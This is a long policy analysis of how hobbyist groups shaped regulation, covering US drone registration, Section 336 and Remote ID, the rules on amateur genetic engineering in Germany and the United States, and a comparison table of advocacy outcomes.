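The estimated risk was about one death in 21 million flight hours, which the task force considered acceptable. Most of the inputs were rough assumptions. If drones failed once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 100, the estimated risk would be ten times lower and a heavier drone might have met the same standard. The calculation also covered only people on the ground, although the government's main worry was a collision with an aircraft.

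The FAA adopted the 250-gram threshold anyway. From December 2015, anyone flying a model that weighed more than that and less than 55 pounds had to register online, pay $5, and mark each aircraft with their registration number. One registration covered all of a hobbyist's aircraft. Failing to register could bring a civil penalty of up to $27,500, and criminal penalties of up to $250,000 in fines and three years in prison. AMA objected that its members already marked their models with a name or membership number. Nearly 300,000 people registered in the first month.

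### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a model flyer in the Washington area, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. He represented himself, with support from the think tank TechFreedom. On May 19, 2017, three judges ruled in his favour.

Kavanaugh wrote that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". Congress had banned any rule "regarding a model aircraft", and the registration rule explicitly applied to model aircraft.

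The FAA argued that older laws already required owners to register every aircraft, and that it was merely starting to enforce them for models. The court disagreed because the FAA had never read those laws that way, and because the rule put new duties, fees and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the agency. The FAA also pointed out that the 2012 act was meant to improve safety. The court accepted that registration might help, but said the act's general purpose could not override its specific ban.

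Taylor also challenged a September 2015 FAA circular that replaced the agency's 1981 advice and barred model aircraft from a zone around Washington. He lost because the law gave him 60 days to challenge it and he waited about four months. The judges therefore never decided whether Section 336 blocked that restriction too.

The ruling freed hundreds of thousands of people outside AMA from registering, although Congress had written the exemption for a well-organised hobby. The court relied on the act's definition of a model aircraft, which covered aircraft flown for fun within the operator's sight, and did not discuss the condition that flyers follow an organisation's guidelines. More than 800,000 hobbyists had registered by then, while AMA had about 200,000 members.

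Kavanaugh added that Congress could repeal or amend the ban: "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not." Congress restored registration less than seven months later. Wiley Rein's *Just in Time for the Holidays, Drone Registration is Back* (2017) explains that the provision was part of a 740-page defence act that President Trump signed that December, and notes that the FAA had not yet fined anyone for failing to register.

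### Who wanted Section 336 repealed?

The 2017 fix restored only the registration requirement, so the FAA still could not make hobbyists fit their drones with Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position.

This mattered to companies because security officials were holding back rules that would let drones fly routinely over people or out of the operator's sight. According to *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, the FAA had made clear it needed Remote ID before it could write those rules. Exempting hobbyists would make the system less useful, because police who saw a drone without a signal could not tell whether it was a lawful model or a threat. The general counsel of the Transportation Department said that "all civilian drones" in the national airspace needed Remote ID.

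Airlines, airline pilots and air traffic controllers asked Congress in February 2018 to give the FAA full authority over drones. The previous September, a hobbyist's drone had hit an Army helicopter near New York. In April the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, called on Congress to replace Section 336.

In its reply, printed in McNabb's *The Argument Over Section 336* (2018), AMA said that it managed the safety of its 200,000 members, which left the FAA more time for commercial drones, and that model flyers had been developing unmanned aircraft since the 1930s. It urged Congress not to let "for-profit companies" abolish part of a hobby with an eighty-year safety record.

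AMA also conceded that Section 336 might need "tweaks" to clarify whom it covered, and that Remote ID made sense for drones above some threshold of weight and capability. The argument about the FAA's workload was reasonable for AMA's own members, but it did not apply to the much larger number of flyers whom AMA neither trained nor supervised.

That April the House passed an aviation bill with two conflicting amendments. Mark Sanford's amendment would have created a separate class of "recreational" drones for the FAA to regulate and kept most of the ban for simpler models. Peter DeFazio's would have let the FAA apply general drone rules, including Remote ID, to every hobbyist. Sanford's version was closer to what AMA wanted.

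The final act was closer to DeFazio's. It repealed Section 336 and let the FAA apply Remote ID and other general safety and security rules to recreational flyers. AMA asked its members to campaign against the bill, while manufacturers and other groups supported a single set of rules. The president signed the bill on October 5, 2018.

By 2018, the exemption covered a much larger group than when Congress wrote it in 2012, and it stood in the way of an industry that had barely existed then. Weaker advocacy is an unlikely explanation for the loss, because AMA was at least as well organised in 2018 as it had been in 2012. Taylor's victory probably hastened the repeal by showing that the FAA could not get around Section 336 by interpretation, but pressure for Remote ID would have made the section a target anyway.

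### The exemption that replaced it

Congress spared hobbyists the full commercial rules. Section 349 of the 2018 act lets them fly without a pilot's certificate if they meet eight conditions. *FAA Reauthorization Explained* (McNabb, 2018) summarised most of these conditions shortly before the bill passed.

- The flight must be purely recreational. Photographing a house to help a friend sell it does not count, even if nobody pays.
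- The flyer must follow the safety guidelines of a community-based organisation that the FAA recognises. The FAA has recognised AMA and several smaller groups, and flyers do not have to join one.
- The flyer must keep the aircraft in sight, or have an observer standing alongside who does. This lets people race drones while wearing video goggles.
- The aircraft must give way to manned aircraft and not interfere with them.
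- In controlled airspace, which is mostly around airports, the flyer needs the FAA's permission in advance. Section 336 had required only notice.
- In uncontrolled airspace the limit is 400 feet, the height that the FAA had merely suggested in 1981. A 2024 act relaxed this limit for approved club sites.
- The flyer must pass a safety test. The test is free and online, and people can correct their wrong answers as they go, so it is closer to a lesson than an examination.
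- The flyer must register and mark the aircraft, unless it is under the 250-gram line.

Anyone who breaks a condition loses the exemption for that flight and falls under Part 107, the FAA's general rule for small drones. Part 107 requires a certificate, and applicants must be at least 16 and pass a supervised examination. Models above 55 pounds remain legal if they meet an organisation's approved standards and fly from a fixed site.

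AMA therefore kept an official role, but it now has to develop its guidelines in coordination with the FAA, which also decides whether AMA qualifies as a community-based organisation. Under Section 336, those guidelines had helped to keep the FAA from regulating model aircraft.

### Remote ID

The FAA used its new authority in January 2021, when it published the Remote ID rule. The rule applies to every drone that requires registration. During flight, the drone must broadcast a serial number or temporary code, its position, height and speed, and the pilot's position. It sends these by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick them up. The signal does not include the owner's name, but the FAA can match the number to its register.

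A hobbyist has three ways to comply. The first is to buy a drone with Remote ID built in. The second is to attach a small broadcast module, which reports the take-off point instead of the flyer's changing position. Owners of home-built aircraft usually choose a module, and can move it from one model to another. The third is to fly without broadcasting at an FAA-recognised identification area, usually a club field. Only community-based organisations and educational institutions can apply for these areas, and they have to renew the approval every four years.

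The exemption for club fields was much weaker in the FAA's draft of December 2019. Clubs would have had 12 months to apply, and the FAA would have accepted no new sites after that, so the number of sites could only have fallen. The draft would also have required most drones to send their data over the internet. The FAA received about 53,000 comments, many of them from hobbyists, and dropped both the application deadline and the internet requirement.

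DJI and others had also opposed the internet requirement, so hobbyists don't deserve all the credit for its removal. The change to the rule on club fields is better evidence of hobbyists' influence, because drone companies had little reason to care about it. The FAA has since approved more than a thousand sites, but they are of little use to someone who flies alone or lives far from a club.

Tyler Brennan, who owned RaceDayQuads, an online shop for racing drones, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the rule. He argued that making flyers broadcast their position was a warrantless search, which the Fourth Amendment restricts, and that the FAA had made procedural errors. He could not argue that Congress had forbidden the rule, because Section 336 had been repealed.

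The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. It reasoned that people normally fly drones in the open and so can't expect their location during a flight to stay private. It allowed for a later challenge if the authorities used the data in a way that invaded someone's privacy. Flyers had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA did not enforce the rule until March 2024 because modules were scarce and many club sites were still awaiting approval.

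### Model clubs in Europe

Article 16 of the European Union's 2019 drone regulation lets national authorities authorise a model aircraft club or association to operate under its own procedures. The authorisation can depart from the general rules, for example by allowing flights above the usual limit of 120 metres. Members still have to register, but the club may do it for them. European flyers never had protection as strong as Section 336, but regulators who wanted to control camera drones did not first have to abolish the arrangement for clubs.

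### Foreign-made drones and parts

Section 336 restricted only the FAA, so it could not have protected flyers from the FCC even if Congress had kept it. In December 2025, the FCC put foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List for reasons unrelated to flying. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), officials feared that foreign governments could use the equipment for surveillance or attacks, including at the coming World Cup and Olympics, and wanted the United States to make its own drones.

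Hobbyists had no chance to comment. A group of government agencies sent the FCC its finding on December 21, and the FCC published the listing the next day. The FCC said the law required the listing once security agencies had made such a finding. The AMA had asked for relief that March, but from the Commerce Department in a separate proceeding.

The effect on people who build their own aircraft depends on which parts need FCC approval. The FCC (2026) explained in January that the listing did not require approval for any new kind of device, and that generic batteries had probably never needed it. A camera counts as a drone component only if it is designed mainly for drones. Electronic Design's *FCC Partially Walks Back Its Recent Drone and Parts Ban* (2026) found the status of motors and batteries unclear, because the FCC had listed both as critical components. The FCC's explanation suggests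 that builders can still import a plain motor with no radio.

Radio equipment is a bigger problem. Someone building a racing drone needs a control receiver and usually a video transmitter. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) points out that even a new variant of an approved device needs fresh approval. The parts available to builders could therefore become outdated.

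FCC rules let a person make up to five low-power radio devices for personal use without approval, provided that they are not from a kit and not for sale. This exemption helps someone who can design a transmitter, but most drone builders buy theirs.

The AMA expected little trouble for traditional models. In *Updates on FCC decision*, Rodden (2026) wrote for the association that customs codes often class such aircraft as toys, and that inspectors could not reasonably separate their parts from countless other shipments. Advanced multirotor drones were more likely to attract attention. This prediction about enforcement gives flyers no legal protection, and importers who rely on it could have trouble if customs practice changes.

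The June 2026 exception for toy drones was little use to builders because its conditions exclude most of what a hobbyist would want to modify. The exception limits weight, speed and flight time, and *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that a toy may operate no more than 100 metres from its user. Steptoe adds that the toy may not have a programmable radio or an attachment point for extra equipment.

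In July the FCC proposed going further, with two plans to stop the import and sale of some drones it had already approved. Rupprecht Law (2026), a firm that specialises in drones, describes both. One names nine companies, which the FCC says have a very small share of the market. The other is a capability-based rule for foreign-made "military-grade" equipment from any company. It would apply to drones that have thermal cameras or laser scanners, can spray chemicals, or fly in coordinated swarms, including those in light shows. People could keep using equipment they already owned.

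The second plan would also class any drone of 55 pounds or more as military-grade. The FCC took this figure from the FAA's definition of a small unmanned aircraft, much as ATF had applied a limit for small model rocket motors to adults' motors. The FCC reasoned that heavier drones have the range and payload for military missions. The Academy of Model Aeronautics replied in *Make Your Voice Heard* (2026) that its members had flown models above that weight safely for decades under its own inspection programme. It gave them template letters to send to the FCC before comments closed on September 2.

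AMA's safety record addresses only part of the FCC's case. It shows that club members fly large models carefully, but the FCC was worried about what anyone could do with an imported aircraft of that size. AMA's evidence better supports a narrower exception for large models that an association has inspected. Congress included one in Section 336, and the FAA still allows such models to fly.

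## Why is home genetic engineering restricted in Germany and mostly allowed in the United States?

Germany restricts home genetic engineering and the United States mostly allows it, mainly because their lawmakers chose to regulate different things before anyone sold gene-editing kits by mail. German law covers the technique of genetic engineering, so it applies to everyone who uses it. American rules mostly cover federally funded research, products for sale and a list of dangerous pathogens, and few home experiments involve any of these. Amateur biologists never had an exemption like the one American model flyers won and lost.

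### What amateur biologists do

Amateur biology (also called DIY biology or biohacking) emerged in American cities in the early 2000s. Hobbyists grow fungi, build cheap laboratory equipment, read DNA and sometimes alter it. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes a dog breeder who hopes to correct a mutation that gives Dalmatians bladder stones, and glowing beer made with a jellyfish gene. It also describes the Open Insulin Project, which began in 2015 and aims to sell insulin for $7 a vial instead of the usual $175 to $300.

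In 2012 and 2013, researchers turned CRISPR into a method for changing DNA at a chosen place. Few amateurs could edit genes before then. A beginner's kit now costs about $200 and typically alters a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria.

Some amateurs work at home, while others join a community laboratory, a shared workspace where members typically pay dues for equipment and training. Well-known examples are Genspace in New York and BioCurious in California, which raised $35,000 from the public to open. Most community laboratories allow only work at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels. BioCurious bans members from injecting anything and requires genetically modified material to stay in the laboratory. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, it also requires everyone who works with biological materials, including trained scientists, to take a safety course.

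Many of these amateurs have scientific training. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) reports that 76% of respondents to a 2021 survey had a natural science degree or were studying for one. The survey had only 152 usable responses, from people who chose to take part, so the true share could be quite different.

### Two legal starting points

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, passed in 1990, allows genetic engineering only in a suitable facility that the authorities monitor, under a qualified project manager. It does not exempt small home experiments. A hobbyist can comply by joining a registered laboratory or setting one up, but setting one up costs far more than buying a kit.

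American law divides the subject among several agencies, and each has limits that leave room for hobbyists:

- The National Institutes of Health oversees research that has federal funding or takes place at institutions receiving it.
- The Environmental Protection Agency regulates microbial pesticides and other engineered microbes meant for commercial use. Its power over unpaid home research is unclear.
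- The Department of Agriculture regulates field trials and sales of plants engineered with known plant pests.
- The FDA regulates medical products, including gene therapies.

Separate laws control possession of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whoever owns them. But someone who alters harmless bacteria at home with their own money generally needs no federal permit.

This freedom exists because existing laws leave a gap, and no law expressly protects it. Congress debated model aircraft and decided to protect them in 2012, but it did not do the same for home genetic engineering, and hobbyists do not seem to have lobbied for such protection. Congress or a state could therefore restrict the hobby without repealing anything. Mehlman and colleagues think an outright ban might conflict with constitutional protections for speech and scientific inquiry, but those protections would be a less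 certain defence than a written exemption.

### The Kurtz case

Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, faced a four-year prosecution even though the United States had no licensing law for home genetic engineering. He belonged to the Critical Art Ensemble, a group that used biology in art about genetically modified crops and germ warfare. Kurtz was a professional artist rather than a hobbyist, but he kept bacteria and laboratory equipment at home, as many hobbyists do.

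Kurtz's wife died of heart failure in May 2004. The police who came to the house saw the petri dishes and called the FBI, which detained Kurtz for 22 hours on suspicion of bioterrorism. Dozens of agents searched the house, some in protective suits. *Exhibit showcases Buffalo artist's legal battle* (Thompson, 2008) reported that the investigation kept him out of his home for eight days. State health officials found nothing dangerous in the house.

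A grand jury then indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors said Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had helped him obtain $256 worth of bacteria that Kurtz could not buy as a private individual. The charge carried up to 20 years in prison, although it concerned only how he had obtained the bacteria.

A federal judge dismissed the indictment in April 2008 as "insufficient on its face", meaning the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if prosecutors had proved them. The microbiologist Richard Ebright said the case "had no substance" (Katsnelson, 2008, *Bioterror art case dismissed*). Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the court fined him $500.

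The case showed hobbyists that police could treat ordinary equipment found in a house as evidence of terrorism. It also showed why suppliers matter. Kurtz was allowed to own the bacteria, but prosecutors tried to treat breaking a supplier's restriction on who could buy them as a serious crime.

### The FBI makes friends

The FBI set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2006 and gave it an outreach programme for synthetic biology, led by agent Edward You. From 2009 the bureau sent people to amateur biologists' meetings and laboratories. It later organised annual conferences with safety training and helped sponsor iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. Some community laboratories began telling agents about their events and experiments.

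This relationship gave the FBI contacts who might notice a dangerous newcomer, and gave hobbyists someone who could explain their equipment to the local police. But it also let the FBI keep watch on the hobbyists. Jason Bobe, co-founder of the network DIYbio.org, joked in 2010 that 30% of its mailing list's members were spammers and the rest were law-enforcement officials.

European biohackers were warier, and in 2016 the journalist Howard Wolinsky reported in the journal EMBO Reports that they were still sceptical of American law enforcement's intentions. They also had less to gain, because good relations with the FBI could not change what a German state inspector would allow.

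Hobbyists meanwhile tried to write their own rules. In 2011, meetings in North America and Europe each adopted a code of ethics, but the only safety instruction in either was "Adopt safe practices". The rocket hobbyists' safety code was much more specific, and an official could check a motor or a launch site against it.

In 2013 DIYbio.org opened a service in which volunteer experts answered safety questions, but the service closed because liability insurance cost too much. DIYbio.org largely stopped work in 2018. In 2020 organisers of community laboratories published a 260-page safety handbook. American law does not rely on any of these efforts, so they are not recognised self-regulation.

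Mehlman and colleagues conclude that the FBI monitors the hobby successfully and that community laboratories supervise their members well enough. They know of no dangerous lapses. That is somewhat reassuring about the laboratories, where other people would probably notice a serious accident, but less so about people working alone.

### The German warning of January 2017

In November 2016, German officials met to discuss the cheap gene-editing kits that people could now order from the United States, a spokesperson for the federal consumer protection office (BVL) told Gizmodo. The BVL published a warning on January 25, 2017, according to Renewable Carbon's *Biokits with Do-It-Yourself genetic engineering could involve a criminal act*. Anyone who used such a kit outside a registered facility risked a fine of up to €50,000, or up to three years in prison if the experiment released genetically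 modified organisms.

The warning did not create a new offence. The state authorities that enforce the act explained it in similar terms, and Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg, the state's regional authorities, cited the sections on facilities and fines. Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen, the inspectorate in Lower Saxony, noted that the rule applies only if the kit contains genetically modified organisms or the user makes them. Other biology experiments at home therefore remain legal.

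German authorities in Hamburg and Düsseldorf judged the kits by the technique used, so low risk did not exempt the user. Greenpeace (2018) published their 2017 answers to questions about the kits. Hamburg's environment authority thought the work was probably in the lowest safety class, but still counted it as genetic engineering. The Düsseldorf authority had no doubt that the work was genetic engineering.

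Two months after the federal warning, Bavaria's health and food safety authority reported finding disease-causing bacteria in an American kit that was supposed to contain only a harmless laboratory strain. This was a good reason to test imported kits, but it does not by itself justify banning genetic engineering at home, because products that don't involve the technique can also be contaminated.

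Josiah Zayner, whose company The Odin sold such kits, worried that other European countries would copy Germany, but most of the German amateurs Eireiner interviewed accepted the restrictions. One said there was "so much more that you can do than just engineering bacteria". In a second paper, *Envisioning grassroots science* (2025), Eireiner found that most German community laboratories avoid genetic modification altogether.

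This evidence probably understates the law's effect. Eireiner interviewed only eight Germans, whom she found largely through events and referrals, so she may have missed people who wanted to edit genes at home but gave up or kept quiet. Interviewees who ran community spaces complained about the cost of meeting laboratory regulations, and several did not know which agency to ask for advice.

### Did notification duties shrink Britain's laboratories?

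Britain also restricts genetic engineering. Anyone who wants to genetically modify organisms must first notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, of the premises they will use. Only two community laboratories, one in London and one in Cambridge, had such notifications in 2022. Some observers blame this requirement for the small number of community laboratories in Britain.

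The organisers Eireiner interviewed mostly suspected other causes, such as high rents, a shortage of suitable buildings and a lack of funding. Some thought the craze had passed. Memberships also fell sharply when the Covid-19 pandemic began, so the laboratories lost fees and volunteers. In Manchester, organisers gave up their biology laboratory to pursue other projects.

The timing also counts against the claim. Britain's current regulations date from 2014, and one organiser said the hobby peaked around 2016 or 2017. Rules already in force while the hobby was growing cannot easily explain why it later shrank, unless officials began to enforce them differently. Most interviewees said regulators had never contacted them.

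The rules could still have kept the number of laboratories low from the start. One organiser praised the official guidance and said no British policy had been a barrier to their own laboratory, but also called the barriers to genetic engineering "very, very, very high", because a beginner in Britain cannot start at home as some Americans do. The notification requirement probably did more to prevent home laboratories than to close community ones.

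### Zayner's injection and the FDA

In October 2017 Zayner injected himself with CRISPR material during a livestream, trying to disable a gene that limits muscle growth. The injection did not make him more muscular. The stunt drew attention to a use of gene editing that BioCurious and other community laboratories already prohibited.

The FDA responded the next month with a public statement warning that it was illegal to sell gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, without the agency's authorisation. Bionity's *Do not try CRISPR at home* explains that the agency considers any use of CRISPR gene editing in humans to be gene therapy.

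The FDA's warning was about sales and did not announce a ban on self-injection or on altering bacteria at home. The agency's power over private experiments is also limited, because it may not cover treatments made without any product or component from interstate commerce. The FDA might need a warrant to inspect a home, and it could hardly inspect thousands of them. By early 2023 it had taken no enforcement action against any individual amateur, according to Mehlman and colleagues.

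### What California's law requires

A 2019 California law requires sellers of home gene-editing kits to include a warning, although some accounts describe it as a ban. The statute, California Legislature's *Gene therapy kits* (2019), prohibits selling a gene therapy kit in the state "unless the seller includes a notice" saying that the kit is not for self-administration. The notice must appear on the seller's website before the sale and on the package.

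The law therefore regulates labels, much as the American law of 1960 did for hazardous household products. It requires nothing from the buyer and contains no penalty of its own. Senator Ling Ling Chang, who wrote the law, said in Technology Networks' *First CRISPR Law* that she wanted to prevent "safety mishaps by amateur users". The legislature passed it unanimously.

The law's definition of a kit narrows its scope further. A gene therapy kit is a collection of materials for gene therapy experiments, and the law defines gene therapy as changing genes or cells "for therapeutic use", so a kit for altering bacteria in a dish doesn't clearly qualify. Mehlman and colleagues cite an MIT Technology Review report that no product then on sale met the definition.

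Zayner's provocative self-injection probably caused this law, which was very mild. California legislators said they did not want to stifle innovation. They treated self-injection as a consumer safety problem and left the rest of the hobby alone.

### Should regulators aim for full compliance?

In 2019 the legal scholars Patricia Zettler, Christi Guerrini and Jacob Sherkow argued in the journal Science that regulators should work with biohackers rather than aim for perfect compliance. They thought that the FDA had considerable authority over the field but that community rules and participation were also necessary.

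The practical case for this approach is strong. The agency cannot watch every home, and amateurs who expect punishment have a reason to hide their work from people who could point out its dangers. Mehlman and colleagues make a similar argument and propose a voluntary review board for amateur projects. To encourage participation, the board could offer liability insurance to people who submit their plans.

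Canada has made a more deliberate effort to engage with amateur biologists. Its Public Health Agency held national meetings for them in 2016 and 2020 and kept in touch with their laboratories. Of the three national groups Eireiner interviewed, the eight Canadians were the most positive about their regulators. One thought officials trusted them because "they recognise we're not Josiah Zayner".

The agency had added no new rules, which gave hobbyists another reason to like it. Their approval does not show that the meetings made anyone safer, and a person who ignores community laboratories may also ignore an invitation to a meeting. The AMA had the same difficulty reaching drone owners who never joined a club.

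### How DNA screening reaches amateurs

Many experiments need DNA with a particular sequence, which a laboratory can order from a company or make with a benchtop machine. Under screening rules, the supplier compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Because these rules apply to the supply of DNA, they can affect American amateurs whose experiments need no licence.

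Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening before the law required it. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (an industry group) and some other suppliers agreed to ship only to valid business addresses, which excludes private homes. The easiest legal way for an amateur to get synthetic DNA may therefore be to join a community laboratory that a supplier accepts as a customer.

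In April 2024 the White House science office made screening a condition of federal research funding. Under its framework, federally funded scientists could buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. On May 5, 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) found that the order left the future of screening uncertain.

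The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from officially approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to a Science report summarized in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by mid-October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is largely responsible for making it work, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the institute will get enough money.

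The policy does not directly bind hobbyists who spend their own money. Its effect on them depends on whether suppliers use the same checks for everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will. Companies that have to build a system of checks for university customers might find it simpler to use it for all orders, or to stop selling to individuals.

### The bills that would cover everyone

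NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening beyond federally funded science. The 2025 order had called for legislative proposals within 180 days. The campaign group ARI (2025) wanted the White House to work with Congress sooner, arguing that agencies needed clearer authority over research that isn't federally funded.

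The main Senate proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or machines that make it to customers in the United States to screen orders and verify the "identity and legitimacy of customers". The Commerce Department would have a year to write the regulations.

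The bill does not define legitimacy, which could be a serious problem for amateurs. A hobbyist can prove their identity fairly easily with a passport, but legitimacy could mean having a harmless purpose or having an employer. The bill would let suppliers offer faster review to institutions with a good record, such as accredited universities. A community laboratory might qualify, but someone working alone would not.

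Another provision would help hobbyists more by requiring the regulations to exempt clearly non-hazardous sequences and products from customer screening. Most community laboratories do only low-risk work, so a broad list of exemptions could leave many of their orders unaffected. The exemption would depend on what someone buys rather than where they work. A cautious supplier could still refuse a private customer, as some chemical companies do.

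Mehlman and colleagues suggest licensing the buyers instead. The government could issue the licences or let a group of community laboratories do so, as the FCC lets radio amateurs examine each other. A licence would let suppliers recognise legitimate hobbyists. But the scheme would need a lasting organisation to run it, and amateur biologists have had trouble keeping one going.

Hobbyists have had little visible influence on these proposals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents and support from the industry. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

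In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would similarly require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. German amateurs would face this screening in addition to the facility rule, and it could also affect people whose work involves no genetic modification. American policy may affect German amateurs too. Hopkins expects foreign suppliers to adopt American screening standards to keep selling to the United States.

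## When did hobbyists' advocacy win exemptions, and when did it backfire?

Hobbyists' advocacy clearly shaped only a few outcomes in the five hobbies. The strongest examples are the fire code for model rockets, the 2009 court ruling on rocket propellant and the 2012 ban on new rules for model aircraft. In most other cases, hobbyists got part of what they wanted, but a company, a treaty or an agency's own convenience also favored that result. Amateur biologists have had little visible influence on the rules for selling DNA. The evidence that advocacy backfired is also weaker than it looks in the best-known cases, because regulators had other reasons to act.

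### Fifteen episodes

The table's last column grades the evidence that advocacy caused the result. "Documented" means that the decision used the hobbyists' evidence, drafting or description of themselves. "Plausible" means that they asked for something similar, but another cause could explain the result. "Unsupported" means that nobody is known to have asked, that officials gave a different reason, or that hobbyists had asked for something else. "No win" means that they lost or never took part.

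| Rule | What set it off | Who spoke for hobbyists | What they asked for | Result | How long it lasted | Role of advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act, 1912 | Interference; a treaty | Gernsback; a Pennsylvania association | Waves up to 200 metres and above 1,000 | Waves up to 200 metres | Until the 1920s | Plausible |
| Navy radio monopoly bill, 1918 | The Navy's wartime control | American Radio Relay League | Rejection | Committee dropped it | Never revived | Plausible |
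| Amateur radio bands, 1924 | Short waves became valuable | The League | A secure place for amateurs | Reserved bands | Most survive, some narrower | Plausible |
| Model rocket fire code, 1960s | Injuries; local bans | National Association of Rocketry (NAR); manufacturers | A code for factory-made motors | National code | Still in use | Documented |
| Explosives permits for small rocket motors | 1970 explosives law | NAR | No permits for any motor | Exemption up to 62.5 grams | Since 1981, by ATF's account | Unsupported |
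| Bill to exempt rocket propellant, 2003 | New permit law after September 11 | NAR and Tripoli | Exemption by statute | Bill failed | Never took effect | No win |
| Explosives listing of composite propellant | ATF's 1994 letters | NAR and Tripoli | Removal from the list | Court cancelled the listing | Since 2009 | Documented |
| Hazardous toy ban, 1966 | Concern about child safety | Nobody on record | Nothing on record | Chemistry sets exempt | Still in force | Unsupported |
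| Limits on United Nuclear's sales, 2007 | Illegal firework parts | The company | Continued sales | Fine and sales limits | Permanent | No win |
| Section 336, 2012 | Planned drone rule | Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) | Exemption by statute | Ban on new FAA rules | Six years | Documented |
| Repeal of Section 336, 2018 | Cheap drones; Remote ID | AMA | Keep the section | Narrower exemption | Since 2018 | Plausible |
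| Remote ID rule, 2021 | Security concerns | AMA and individual flyers | Better terms for club fields | FAA dropped the application deadline | Since 2021 | Plausible |
| FCC listing of foreign drones, 2025 | Fear of foreign equipment | AMA | Relief for recreational flyers | Exception for toys | Since June 2026 | Unsupported |
| German warning on gene-editing kits, 2017 | Cheap American kits | No organised group | Nothing on record | Home use stays illegal | Ban dates from 1990 | No win |
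| California gene therapy kit law, 2019 | Zayner's self-injection | No organised group | Nothing on record | Warning notice | Since 2020 | Plausible, as provocation |

The grade for Section 336 is based partly on the section's wording. Lawmakers described a "community-based organization" as a membership association that issues safety guidelines and acts as "an advocate for its members". This description fits AMA almost exactly, and Hanson (2012) reprinted it for AMA's members in *AMA in Action*. AMA's president credited Section 336 to the organization's lobbyists and more than 90,000 letters from members.

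The 1912 Radio Act gets a lower grade, although its limits match Gernsback's. He mentioned in his editorial that government officials had been in New York finding out what wavelengths and power amateurs used, so they could have chosen the limits themselves. Amateurs also disagreed about what they wanted. Gernsback boasted of defeating the Roberts plan of 1910, but Howeth records that the only amateur organisation at the 1912 Senate hearing preferred a law similar to that plan.

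Hobby histories make a stronger claim about the Navy's monopoly bill. *The Wayback Machine*, a history of amateur radio, says thousands of letters overwhelmed Congress. The radio website QRZ quotes DeSoto, an early historian of the hobby, who credited the amateurs' new national organisation.

*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) makes both claims harder to accept. In January 1917 the League had vigorously supported an earlier version of the bill, which surprised other amateur groups. When hearings resumed in December 1918, the Navy offered an amendment to appease the amateurs, and Howeth thinks it largely did. The Marconi company led the opposition, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. Howeth was a Navy officer and may have played down the letters. But the amendment suggests that the amateurs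 had enough influence to win better terms, although the bill then failed mainly for other reasons.

### Five explanations

#### An association that can certify and expel

Section 336 exempted only flyers who followed the guidelines of an association like AMA, so Congress could hardly have written it without one. The rocket fire code likewise relied on an association that tested motors. But AMA was just as able to discipline its members in 2018, when it lost the exemption. Chemistry sets became exempt without any association, and rocket flyers won in court because of evidence about burning speeds. A strong association seems to help lawmakers who already want to exempt a hobby, but it does much less to persuade other lawmakers.

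Amateur biologists have this kind of control only inside individual laboratories. BioCurious has a safety committee that can approve, change or reject an experiment, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. The committee has no authority over people who work at home.

#### An activity that officials can define and measure

Most of the lasting exemptions are defined by something officials can easily recognise, such as a wavelength, a weight of propellant or a product sold as a chemistry set. A clear definition can also support a ban, as in Germany, where inspectors only have to decide whether someone used genetic engineering.

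Section 336 defined a model aircraft partly by the flyer's purpose. When shops began selling camera drones, anyone who flew one for fun within sight was flying a model aircraft under the act. A lower weight limit would not have kept the new drones out of the definition, because many of them weighed less than traditional models.

#### Allies in Congress or industry

Senator James Inhofe supported both rocket flyers and model aircraft flyers, with very different results. He was one of seven cosponsors of *S. 724* (2003), the U.S. Senate bill to exempt rocket propellant. The bill stalled within six months because Senators Charles Schumer and Frank Lautenberg placed holds on it, signaling that they would object to a vote.

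Kyte (2003), the rocket associations' lobbyist, reported in *S.724 Status* that Lautenberg's staff had told the associations that somebody might cause panic by launching large rockets near Newark airport. The staff said this possibility alone justified "heavy regulation regardless of the burden imposed". Kyte thought a complete exemption had no chance in the House either.

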